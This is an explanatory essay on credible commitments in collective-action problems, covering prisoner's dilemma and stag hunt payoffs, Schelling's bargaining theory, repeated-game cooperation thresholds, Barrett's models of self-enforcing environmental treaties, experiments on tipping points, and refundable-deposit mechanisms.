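# Credible Binding Commitments in Collective-Action Problems and Technology Races

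## What makes a voluntary promise binding, and a binding promise credible?

A collective-action problem arises when each party gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Countries that share an atmosphere and fishing fleets that share a stock are the textbook cases. Rival states building weapons can face the same problem, as can firms or states competing to develop a technology such as artificial intelligence. The parties often understand the problem and sign an agreement to escape it. But signing doesn't remove each party's incentive to free ride, that is, to benefit from the others' restraint without contributing.

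The agreement lacks commitment. A commitment is a step a party takes now that removes some of its later options or makes them less attractive. A promise or threat is credible if the party will have reason to carry it out when the time comes. Both ideas owe most to the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked them out in the 1950s with haggling, strikes and nuclear deterrence in mind. He shared the 2005 Nobel memorial prize in economics with the mathematician Robert Aumann. The prize's background paper, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), separates two branches of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Cooperative theory starts from the binding agreements that players could make, while non-cooperative theory starts from what each player can do and wants. In non-cooperative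 theory, an agreement binds only if something in the situation makes it bind. Agreements between sovereign states belong almost entirely to this non-cooperative branch.

### A game in which promises are worthless

Two parties, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or cheat, without seeing the other's choice. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
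| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by cheating. Cheating is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Any payoffs in the same order create the dilemma, but their size affects how large a penalty has to be to deter cheating.

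Suppose the two meet beforehand and each promises to cooperate. Their promises don't change the payoffs in the table, so they don't change either party's best choice. Even if B believed A completely, B would get 3 by keeping its own promise and 5 by breaking it. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, makes the general point that a promise is useful to its maker only because it influences what the other party does, so it stops being useful once the other party has acted.

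Taking turns doesn't remove the problem either. David Hume saw this long before game theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. He imagined two neighbouring farmers who could use each other's help, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. The second farmer doesn't expect help tomorrow in return for working today, so he stays at home, and both lose their harvests.

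With a penalty for breaking the promise, a party that promises to cooperate and then cheats loses an amount F, whatever the other does. Cheating on a cooperator now brings 5 − F, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if F is above 2. Cheating on a cheat brings 1 − F, which is less than the 0 from cooperating if F is above 1. So if F is above 2, each party does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both cooperate and get 3, and neither incurs the penalty.

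A penalty between 1 and 2 turns the game into Chicken. With F at 1.5, a party still prefers to cheat on a cooperator (3.5 against 3) but would rather cooperate with a cheater than cheat back (0 against −0.5). In each of the two stable outcomes, one party cheats and the other puts up with it. A partial penalty can therefore replace mutual cheating with a contest over which party exploits the other.

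### When assurance is enough

Some failures to cooperate have a different structure. Suppose the two best payoffs are swapped, so that joint cooperation brings 5 and cheating on a cooperator brings only 3. Each party now wants to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, but still wants to cheat if it expects cheating. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can take a stag together or a hare alone. Mutual cooperation and mutual cheating are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither party gains by switching alone, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma only mutual cheating is an equilibrium.

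In a stag hunt, each party needs enough confidence that the other will cooperate. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 5p to A and cheating is worth 3p + (1 − p), so A should cooperate whenever p is above one third. This threshold depends on the payoffs. In the version that Myerson uses, with payoffs of 50, 40, 20 and 0, it is two thirds. In *The Stag Hunt*, Brian Skyrms attributes the game's difficulty to the tension between risk and mutual benefit, and argues that social philosophers have neglected the game in favour of the prisoner's dilemma.

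Aumann doubted that talk alone settles a stag hunt. In the game above, a party that intends to cheat still prefers the other to cooperate, since that brings it 3 rather than 1. It would therefore say "I will cooperate" whether or not it meant to, so the words carry no information. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, contrasts this conjecture with the view of the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, who suspected that talk would work anyway. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) ran experiments on the question in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing*, and their results were closer to Aumann's view. Agreements to play an equilibrium were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice. So assurance is enough in a stag hunt if the other party believes it, but talk alone may not convince them.

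The two games call for different remedies, and people who disagree about whether a pledge will hold often disagree, without saying so, about which game the parties are in. A penalty can also turn the original game into a stag hunt. Suppose a party is fined 3 only if it cheats while the other keeps its word. The fine cuts the reward for cheating on a cooperator from 5 to 2 but leaves the payoff for mutual cheating at 1. Neither party then wants to exploit the other, but mutual distrust can still make the agreement fail.

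### Schelling on tying one's own hands

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) began from the paradox that a party can gain power over another through a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Its main example is a man who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him and would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher is useless, because the seller knows he would. But suppose he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, so the seller can only take the offer or leave it.

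A hidden commitment, such as a buyer's bet that the seller doesn't know about, limits its maker's options without changing what the other side expects. It can even prevent a sale. Schelling imagined two bargainers who send binding offers by post, each signing before the other's letter arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible positions, and there is no sale. People must also be able to see whether a promise has been kept. If a country agrees to stimulate its exports "as much as possible", nobody can tell whether it has done so. Schelling advised writing the bargain in terms of something people can observe, such as a stated increase in exports, even when that is not quite what the parties care about.

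Schelling also noticed a weakness in the bet. If the buyer loses, the $5,000 goes to the third person, so the group as a whole loses nothing. The seller can therefore offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer. The third person has reason to accept, because otherwise the buyer would buy at $16,000 and owe him nothing. Schelling distinguished such a "transfer cost" from a "real cost", which nobody can hand back. Any penalty that someone has the power to waive has the same weakness.

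Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) distinguishes plain commitments, threats, warnings and promises. A plain commitment fixes what a party will do. A threat fixes how a party will respond, when it would rather not respond that way if the occasion arose. If it would want to respond that way anyway, it is only giving a warning, as when a householder tells a trespasser that he will call the police. A promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who can enforce it or release the promiser from it. A successful threat never has to be carried out, but a successful promise has to be kept, and a promise of continuing restraint has to be kept for as long as the temptation lasts.

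The number of promises needed depends on the order of moves. Schelling showed that in a game structured like a prisoner's dilemma, both parties must be able to make enforceable promises if they choose at the same moment. If they choose in turn, only the second mover needs to be able to make one. Hume's farmers would both have saved their corn if the one whose field came first could have pledged something he would forfeit if he didn't help in return.

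Schelling treated the strength of a commitment as a matter of degree by attaching a finite penalty to breaking it. In one of his games the penalty has to exceed 2, as in the game above. With anything smaller, the player would only be imposing a loss on himself. In another game, one player needs a penalty of at least 3 to make a threat credible and the other needs at least 4. If the only penalty available lies between those figures, only the first player can commit. The same sanction may therefore bind one member of an agreement but not another.

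### Joining, complying and the price of leaving

An agreement can be both voluntary and binding. Parties are free to join or refuse, but those that join face a penalty if they break it. Most contracts work this way. Schelling pointed out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This right is useful because a firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. Parties accept the penalty because it gives others a reason to rely on their promises.

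That leaves two decisions that are easy to confuse. Participation is the decision to join, and compliance is doing what one agreed to do after joining. A remedy for one can fail to fix the other. Suppose A and B each decide whether to sign a pact that fines a signatory 3 for cheating, and a signature binds at once, whatever the other party does. If both sign, both cooperate and get 3 each. If neither signs, both cheat and get 1 each. If only A signs, A cooperates and gets 0 while B cheats and gets 5. These are the same payoffs as in the original game, so the parties now face the same dilemma over whether to sign. Any signatory would comply, but neither party will sign.

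In this two-party case, the solution is a pact that enters into force only when both have signed. A lone signatory is still free to cheat and gets 1, the same as if it had not signed. If both sign, each can get 3, so signing is never worse than staying out. With many parties, it is much harder to design a pact that no one prefers to stay out of.

Legal form is a poor guide to whether a promise is binding. In the game, a promise binds a party that expects to lose more than 2 by cheating, and a legally binding text may or may not have that effect. Schelling's example is a contractor with no assets, who can sign whatever he likes because a court could take nothing from him. A fine of 3 that a cheat expects to escape half the time is an expected loss of only 1.5. An agreement that members can leave at any time without losing anything is not binding in this sense, whatever its wording. A party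 can also be bound without any law. For example, a union leader who has convinced the members that $2 an hour is the least they should accept may be unable to settle for $1.60 and keep the job.

### Where the cost of breach comes from

The most familiar source of a promise's binding force is an outside enforcer. Schelling wrote that this requires an authority that can punish and a way for it to tell when punishment is due. The authority need not be a legal one. Courts won't enforce illegal price-fixing, but Schelling cited a 1929 report that in one garment trade the price-fixing organisation paid for an explosion as the punishment for price-cutting. Myerson objects that relying on the state leaves unexplained what commits judges and officials to punishing people who break contracts and leaving the rest alone. He answers that officials hold valuable positions only while others recognise them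 as the rightful holders, and would risk losing those positions by ignoring their duties. If he is right, outside enforcement itself depends on continuing relationships. States dealing with one another mostly have no such authority above them, so much of the theory concerns self-enforcing agreements, which hold because no party gains by leaving or breaking them.

Parties can also put something valuable at risk in advance. In the running game, a deposit worth more than 2, which a party forfeits if it cheats, has the same effect as the penalty F. Parties once did this by exchanging hostages. The weakness of this method, as Schelling saw, is that the receiving side has to judge how much the pledge is worth to the giver. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he is fond of her. Money has less of this problem, though a sum that would deter a small firm might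 be trivial to a large one.

Some acts make cheating impossible or pointless. A general who burns the bridges behind his troops removes the option of retreat. Schelling suggested that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness, and that firms that agree to stay out of each other's markets may have to redesign their products so they won't sell there. Such acts go further than a penalty because they remove the 5 from the table instead of reducing it, and nobody has to stand ready to punish. But they also destroy something, and many kinds of restraint involve nothing that can be destroyed. For example, a laboratory that stops a line of research can usually start again.

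The last source is the value of future dealings. A party may keep its word because breaking it would change how others treat it later. The theory gives a definite condition for when this works.

### How patient the parties must be

Suppose A and B play the original game repeatedly, and each sees what the other did before the next round starts. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next round is worth 0.9 now. The discount factor can also represent the probability that there will be a next round. Both parties follow grim trigger, a rule of permanent retaliation under which they cooperate until someone cheats and then cheat forever.

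A party that always cooperates gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A party that cheats now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a party gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the payoff from cheating alone minus the payoff when both cheat. Myerson's version of the dilemma has payoffs of 50, 30 and 20 instead of 5, 3 and 1, and the same formula gives the threshold of two thirds that he reports.

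Repetition in effect supplies the penalty F. Cheating gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round, and those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. At δ = 0.5 that comes to exactly 2. At 0.9 it comes to 18, and at 0.3 to less than 1. The retaliation is also credible, at least for each party taken separately: if B is going to cheat from now on, A does better by cheating too. (The two together would do better to forgive and start again, and that temptation to renegotiate weakens the threat.)

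This result depends on each party seeing a breach promptly and on the stakes staying roughly constant. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, the cheat collects 5 twice before retaliation starts, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71. If one breach were worth 21 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 0.9. If a single successful breach ended the contest, there would be no later rounds in which to retaliate.

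Cooperation also unravels if both parties know which round is the last. In that round there is no future to protect, so both cheat. Knowing this, they cheat in the round before it too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, players in long games of known length behave much like players in games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds. Myerson also shows that cooperation can survive a known end if the final round is a stag hunt. The parties can agree to play its good equilibrium if everyone has behaved and its bad one otherwise. Both outcomes are stable, so both the reward and the punishment are believable.

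When an interaction does not naturally repeat, parties can try to make it repeat. Schelling imagined two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Neither dares to give the whole sum first, but if they alternate small gifts, neither ever risks more than one instalment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that economists took more than forty years to develop the formal argument fully. They found that gradual contributions can raise the total substantially, but reach the efficient level only under strong extra assumptions. The Academy suggests that this may be why disarmament and environmental cooperation tend to go step by step.

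Meeting the patience condition doesn't guarantee cooperation. Cheating in every round is an equilibrium at any level of patience, and the folk theorem shows that patient players also have many equilibria between constant cheating and full cooperation. In laboratory experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2007) found that cooperation fell as players gained experience when the payoffs and the chance of continuing could not support it as an equilibrium. When they could, cooperation sometimes rose with experience, but not always. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey that pooled data from many such experiments, again found cooperation more likely where the theory allows it. The threshold of 0.5 is best read as the point below which steady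 cooperation cannot be sustained, since no retaliation available inside the game is harsher than cheating for ever. Above it, cooperation still depends on the parties coming to expect it of each other.

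## Why do treaties without an enforcer end up either small or shallow?

Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly can hold each other to a promise by threatening to stop cooperating. It is less clear what holds a treaty together when dozens of countries share a resource, each is free to stay out or leave, and no court can compel any of them. The economist Scott Barrett gave the standard answer in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), using two models. In both, when many countries share the resource, a treaty adds little to what they would do without one.

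### How many countries would stay in

In the first model, N identical countries decide whether to sign a pollution treaty. Members choose how much to cut their emissions (their abatement) to maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. A treaty is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. A treaty that meets both conditions is self-enforcing. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces both conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels.

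Barrett worked through a simple case for the FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture. If a country abates q and all countries together abate Q, that country gets

bQ − cq²/2.

Each unit of abatement is worth b to every country, and abating q units costs a country cq²/2. A country outside the coalition weighs its own benefit of b against a marginal cost of cq, so it abates b/c. A coalition of k countries counts the benefit to all its members, so each member abates kb/c, which rises as more countries join.

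With abatement measured in units of b/c and payoffs in units of b²/c, each outsider abates 1 and each member abates k, so total abatement is N − k + k². Each member's payoff is N − k + k²/2, and each outsider's is N − k + k² − 1/2.

Suppose one of the k members leaves. Its abatement falls from k to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2 in costs. It loses k − 1 in benefits because it abates less itself, and another k − 1 because each of the remaining members cuts back by one unit. Its net gain from leaving is

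(k² − 1)/2 − 2(k − 1) = (k² − 4k + 3)/2 = (k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

So every member is willing to stay only if k² − 4k + 3 is at most 0, which means that k is at most 3. A country deciding whether to become the third member is indifferent, and Barrett assumes that it joins. The stable treaty therefore has three members. The condition does not contain b, c or N, so the result is the same for ten countries or two hundred, and whether abatement is cheap or expensive.

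The only punishment for leaving is the remaining members' cutback, which is credible because cutting back is best for them once a member has left. But this punishment grows in proportion to k, while the saving from leaving grows with k².

With ten countries, the payoffs are as follows.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.5 | 95 |
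| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 455 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 500 |

A member of a four-country treaty gets 14 and could get 15.5 by leaving. In a treaty of all ten countries, each gets 50, but a country that left would get 81.5. The three-country treaty raises the total from 95 to 143, a gain of 48 out of a possible 405, or about 12%. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) gives a general formula for this share, equivalent to 12(N − 2)/(N(N − 1)²). The share is 3% for 20 countries and about 0.1% for 100.

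Barrett also pointed out that every country would rather be one of the seven outsiders than one of the three members, and nothing in the model determines which three will sign. Differences between countries would help determine this, since some gain more from joining than others.

### Large treaties where there is little to gain

The number three depends on this particular pair of cost and benefit curves. When Barrett tried other curves, the stable number of members ranged from none to all N. But when N was large, treaties with many members appeared only where full cooperation was worth little more than no cooperation, a result called the "paradox of cooperation".

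Karp and Simon illustrate the paradox with an example from a later book by Barrett. Each of ten countries can abate at most one unit, at a cost of 2.5, and each unit abated is worth 1 to every country. No country would abate alone, and two wouldn't abate together, since a unit is worth only 2 to the pair, but three would. If one of the three left, the other two would stop abating, so each stays and gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 instead of nothing. A fourth country would pay 2.5 to gain 1, so it stays out. The treaty produces a total gain of 22.5, compared with 75 if all ten abated.

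Now suppose that abatement costs 7.5. By the same reasoning, eight countries sign, and they capture 20 out of a possible 25, or 80% of the available gain. Participation has risen from three to eight, but the world is slightly worse off than with the small treaty because most of the possible gain has disappeared.

Later researchers mostly confirmed the pessimism. According to Grabisch and colleagues, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis found in 2006 that a treaty has at most four members when benefits and costs are both quadratic, however many countries there are. Pavlova and de Zeeuw found in 2013 that when countries differ, large stable coalitions exist only if they include countries that benefit a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution. Those countries contribute little to the common effort, so including them makes the treaty larger without cutting emissions much.

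Much of this work relied on simulations. Thirty years after Barrett's paper, Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024) gave a full analytical proof in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, covering the size of stable treaties and the actual and potential gains from them. The proof makes it hard to dismiss the paradox as an accident of the numbers used in simulations, but it does not establish that the underlying assumptions are right.

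### Retaliation that nobody wants to carry out

One such assumption is that countries play only once. If the ten countries play the game repeatedly, grim trigger seems to solve the problem. Barrett showed that it can sustain full cooperation among any number of countries whenever the discount factor is at least one half.

Barrett rejected this solution because the countries would not want to carry out the threat. Permanent retaliation leaves all ten with 9.5 a round when they could go back to 50. The victims lose as much from it as the cheat does, so everyone has a reason to forgive the cheat and resume cooperating. A country that foresees this has little to fear if it cheats.

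An agreement is renegotiation-proof if countries would carry out its punishments rather than agree to call them off. A punishment must be harsh enough that cheating doesn't pay, but it must also leave the punishing countries at least as well off as they were under cooperation, or they will want to go back to cooperating. This gets harder as the number of countries grows. When many countries share a resource, each is responsible for a small part of the problem, so one country's defection does the others little harm, and they would be willing to inflict only a small punishment in return.

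Barrett calculated the limit for a case in which abatement has a constant unit cost and each further unit brings a smaller benefit. Let R be what the first unit is worth to all countries together, divided by what it costs. Even extremely patient countries can sustain full cooperation only if their number does not exceed the smaller of

R − 1 and (2R − 1)/3.

For any R above 2, the second limit is tighter, so the maximum is roughly two thirds of R. These rows come from Barrett's table in the FAO study, for a first unit worth 100. The last column divides the total gain from full cooperation by (N − 1)², which makes the rows comparable for any fixed number of countries.

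| Cost per unit | R | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation | Scaled gain from full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 101 | 67 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 133 | 88 | 0.28 |
| 0.65 | 154 | 102 | 0.21 |

Suppose that 100 countries share the resource. They cannot sustain full cooperation when the cost of abatement is 0.99 or 0.75. They can at 0.65, but full cooperation is then worth less than half as much as at 0.99. As abatement gets cheaper, countries do more of it on their own, which leaves less for a treaty to add. Without a treaty, they would do about 1% of the fully cooperative amount at a cost of 0.99 and about a third at 0.65.

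The gain that matters here is relative to the size of the problem. In another row of the table, the gain and everything else at stake are a hundred times larger, yet the limit is still 67 countries. So a treaty about something important need not be small.

With these costs and benefits, the one-shot model has no stable treaty of any size, whereas the repeated game can support full cooperation among dozens of countries. But the limit only shows when full cooperation is possible, not what a larger group would achieve. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found that the limit varies with the problem, from fewer than three countries to more than 200.

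Barrett found the same pattern when modelling rich countries paying poor ones to conserve biological diversity. In one set of simulations, as conservation became cheaper, the number of donors that could sustain full cooperation rose from 3 to 7 to 23, while the gain from full cooperation among 20 donors fell from 182 to 12 to 0.2. A large number of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty has changed anyone's behaviour.

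### When one more member changes what everyone does

Karp and Simon objected that every model they knew of assumed that marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of abatement, rises at a steady or increasing rate. Ordinary economic theory requires only that it doesn't fall.

A country's decision to join a treaty can be split into two steps. First, the new member raises its abatement to the level of the existing members, which leaves it worse off. Then the whole enlarged coalition raises its abatement together, which benefits the new member. In Barrett's linear-quadratic case, the nth member loses (n − 2)²/2 in the first step and gains 1/2 in the second, so joining is worthwhile only up to n = 3. If marginal cost rises at an increasing rate, the limit is two members.

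But if marginal cost flattens out just beyond the point that existing members have reached, a new member prompts everyone to do much more, and the second step can outweigh the first. Karp and Simon proved that a treaty of any size, even one that includes every country, can be stable under some cost curve of this kind.

If the original marginal cost curve was a straight line, a treaty of all ten countries is stable only if marginal cost rises 64 times more slowly beyond the abatement level that nine members would choose. Each member's abatement would then rise from 9 units to 73 when the tenth country joined. A three-country treaty would still be stable, so the countries could end up with that one instead.

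A more natural case is a choice between technologies. Suppose that countries burn coal, that switching to gas halves a country's emissions at a cost of 0.6, and that switching to solar eliminates them at a cost of 4.7. Eliminating one country's emissions is worth 1 to every country. (The set-up is Karp and Simon's, but the numbers are illustrative.) Eight members acting together would choose gas, and nine would choose solar. In a nine-member treaty, each member gets 9 − 4.7 = 4.3. If one left, the other eight would go back to gas and the leaver would get 8 × 0.5 = 4, so each member stays. But if solar cost 5.05, a member would get only 3.95 and would leave. The only stable treaty would then have two members, both using gas.

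Karp and Simon's result refutes the general claim that treaties with large potential gains must be small. But the large treaties in their examples survive only because the remaining members would cut back sharply if one left, and a 7% rise in the cost of a technology can be enough to remove that effect. Karp and Simon acknowledge this sensitivity.

### What a leaver expects the others to do

In Barrett's first model, a country thinking of leaving assumes that the others will stay. Some economists using cooperative game theory have assumed instead that any departure ends the whole treaty. Then all ten countries stay in, because a country that left would get 9.5 instead of 50. But the nine remaining countries would get 41.5 each by keeping the treaty and only 9.5 each by abandoning it, so a threat to abandon it is no more credible than a threat to retaliate for ever. Grabisch and colleagues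 describe an assumption between these two, in which a far-sighted country works out who else would leave or join after it.

Dynamic models can give the remaining countries a reason to do something other than carry on. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, review several. In a model by Kováč and Schmidt, countries that don't sign a long-term treaty today can negotiate again tomorrow. Countries lose by waiting, but it can be worth it if they expect a better treaty later. A country that stays out therefore can't count on the others to settle for a small treaty that it can exploit. In a model by Karp and Sakamoto, countries abandon small coalitions after one period, but sufficiently patient countries never abandon large ones. Battaglini and Harstad also found that large, long-lived treaties are possible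 when a treaty can't specify how much each country invests in clean technology. But in a model by Rubio and Ulph, membership shrinks as pollution accumulates.

In Colombo and colleagues' own model, the treaty grows. Members contribute to a lasting public good, and the treaty sets how much weight each must give to the others' benefits, from none to as much as its own. Suppose a contribution costs five times what it will ever be worth to the contributor alone. With full weight on the others' benefits, it takes five members to justify contributing. With half weight it takes nine, because 1 + 8 × ½ = 5. In both cases, losing one member would leave too few to justify contributing, so the looser treaty attracts more members.

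If the game has a known end, later contributions bring benefits for less time, so it takes more members to justify them. Membership grows until even all the countries together would not be enough to justify contributing. A looser treaty reaches that point sooner. Colombo and colleagues conclude that broad, shallow and short-lived treaties improve welfare more than narrow, deep and long-lived ones.

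This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that costs and benefits are linear. Under it, a member contributes either as much as it can or nothing, so a "shallow" treaty requires just as much from each member while it lasts. In practice, a looser treaty is likely to require less. *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements* (Eichner and Schopf, 2020) compares a treaty modelled on the Kyoto Protocol with one modelled on the looser Paris Agreement, in a game where countries choose emission cuts, green investment and contract length. The Kyoto-style treaty did better on both emissions and welfare for a large set of economies.

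*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig 2026) distinguishes reaching full cooperation from keeping it. In its model, countries or blocs sign binding agreements that can nest inside one another, and they share the surplus from each new agreement. Heitzig proved that an agreement covering everyone lasts once it forms, even if any single member may terminate it. This result differs from Barrett's largely because one member's withdrawal ends the agreement for everybody, so the leaver cannot benefit from the continued restraint of the others.

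Full cooperation is harder to reach because countries may disagree about how to divide the gains. For example, a country that sells many emission permits may prefer a market that excludes a rival seller to a global one. Heitzig proved that countries reach full cooperation if there are three of them, if they care little enough about the future, or if they all prefer every global agreement to every smaller one. In other cases, it is an open question whether countries could keep forming and dissolving partial agreements forever. The model also assumes that countries can make side payments of any size.

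Grabisch and colleagues modeled a treaty with an exit cost, which could be a payment or damage to a country's reputation. Countries in their model join or leave one at a time and differ in how much pollution harms them. They found that an exit cost can enlarge the stable coalition. In Barrett's ten-country game, a country gains 31.5 by leaving a treaty of all ten, so an exit cost above 31.5 would keep everyone in. It would not get them to join, though, because a country considering whether to become the fourth member would still get 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out.

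### When the danger itself does the punishing

In the cases so far, every unit of abatement helps a little. Some dangers instead have a threshold, such as the point at which a fish stock collapses or an ice sheet starts to break up irreversibly. If everyone knows where the threshold is, a country that does less than its share may bring on the disaster for itself as well as everyone else. That gives countries a reason to keep their promises even without an enforcer.

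Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, playing in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, knowing that neither was binding.

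The game had four versions, each played by ten groups. The threshold was either 150 or a random number between 100 and 200, and the loss was either €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20. Uncertainty about the loss did no harm. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided catastrophe. None of the 20 that didn't know it did, and only four of them reduced the probability below 100%. Mean contributions were 151 and 156 chips in the two versions with a known threshold, and 77 and 80 in the two with an unknown one, though the groups facing an unknown threshold had proposed higher targets, averaging about 167.

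The students' incentives explain the difference. If nine players contribute 15 chips each and the threshold is 150, the tenth can save about €5 by leaving out the expensive chips, but then loses €15 to the catastrophe, so the game is a coordination problem like the stag hunt. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. The buyer gets €0.20 for a €1 chip while the group as a whole gets €2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

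By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than about 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with five ranges centred on 150, each played by ten groups of ten people.

| Threshold | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer, within the range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
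|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | none | 18% |

Cooperation broke down almost exactly where the theory predicted. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that didn't contribute enough to be certain of escaping still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. The results in the top and bottom rows match those of the 2012 experiment and probably come from the same groups, so they are not independent confirmation. The students also behaved less selfishly than the theory predicts. When the range was wide, many bought the cheap chips although the predicted contribution was zero.

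The pledges were non-binding in all five versions, yet almost everyone kept them when the threshold was known and few did when it was very uncertain. A record of kept promises may therefore reflect the parties' incentives more than their trustworthiness. Groups were still vulnerable to individual players even when the threshold was known. In each of the two failures in the 2012 experiment, a single player had contributed far less than pledged.

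Better science might narrow the uncertainty in time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in groups of six, who contributed over ten rounds. Some groups initially knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, then received a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 didn't help, but one that narrowed it to $108–132 increased contributions and reduced the risk of catastrophe, though not reliably.

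*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell), a larger follow-up with 750 people in groups of five, gives less support to the idea that a known threshold is enough. All 25 groups succeeded when they knew the threshold was 100 tokens, half of their combined tokens. When they knew it was 150, three quarters of the total, only 64% succeeded. Of the groups told that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 tokens, 28% reached 150. Other groups began with an expected threshold of 100 and learned halfway through that it was close to 150. They raised their contributions sharply, but only 28% reached 150 after a moderately precise warning and 36% after a very precise one, neither a significant improvement.

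## Can refundable deposits and entry thresholds hold parties to their word?

In Barrett's models, a country that leaves a treaty loses only the benefit of whatever the remaining members stop doing in response, which is too little to hold a large treaty together. A refundable deposit adds a direct loss, because each party pays a sum on joining and gets it back only if it complies. A deposit alone gives nobody a reason to join, so proposals usually pair it with a minimum participation rule, which brings the agreement into force only when enough parties have joined. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, require every party to join.

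### Paying first, contributing second

Suppose five players each have 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a common pool. Every token in the pool pays 0.4 to each of the five players, so it is worth 2 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. If all five contribute everything, each gets 0.4 × 100 = 40. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player cheats by contributing nothing while the other four contribute everything, the cheat gets 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 52.

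Gerber and Wichardt's mechanism adds a stage before this game:

1. Each player decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral holder.
2. The holder announces who has paid. If anyone has not, the holder returns every deposit and the players play the ordinary game, with no penalty for keeping their tokens.
3. If all five have paid, each decides how much to contribute.
4. The holder refunds the players who contributed all 20 tokens and keeps the deposits of the rest.

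Once everyone has paid the deposit, a player who contributes nothing keeps 20 tokens but forgoes the 8 they would have returned, a gain of 12. If the others contribute and the deposit is 13, cheating brings 52 − 13 = 39, while contributing brings 40. The gain from cheating is 12 whatever the others do, because a token in the pool always returns 0.4 to its owner. Any deposit above 12 therefore makes full contribution a player's best choice, whether or not they trust the others. Unlike the two-party game, this one has no middle range of penalties that would turn it into Chicken.

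In the first stage, a player whose four partners have all paid gets 40 by paying and 20 by refusing. If any partner has refused, the player ends up with 20 either way, because a deposit already paid is refunded. Paying is therefore never worse than refusing, and it is better when everyone else pays. The pact can still fail, because if two players refuse, neither can make it succeed by paying alone, so neither has a reason to switch.

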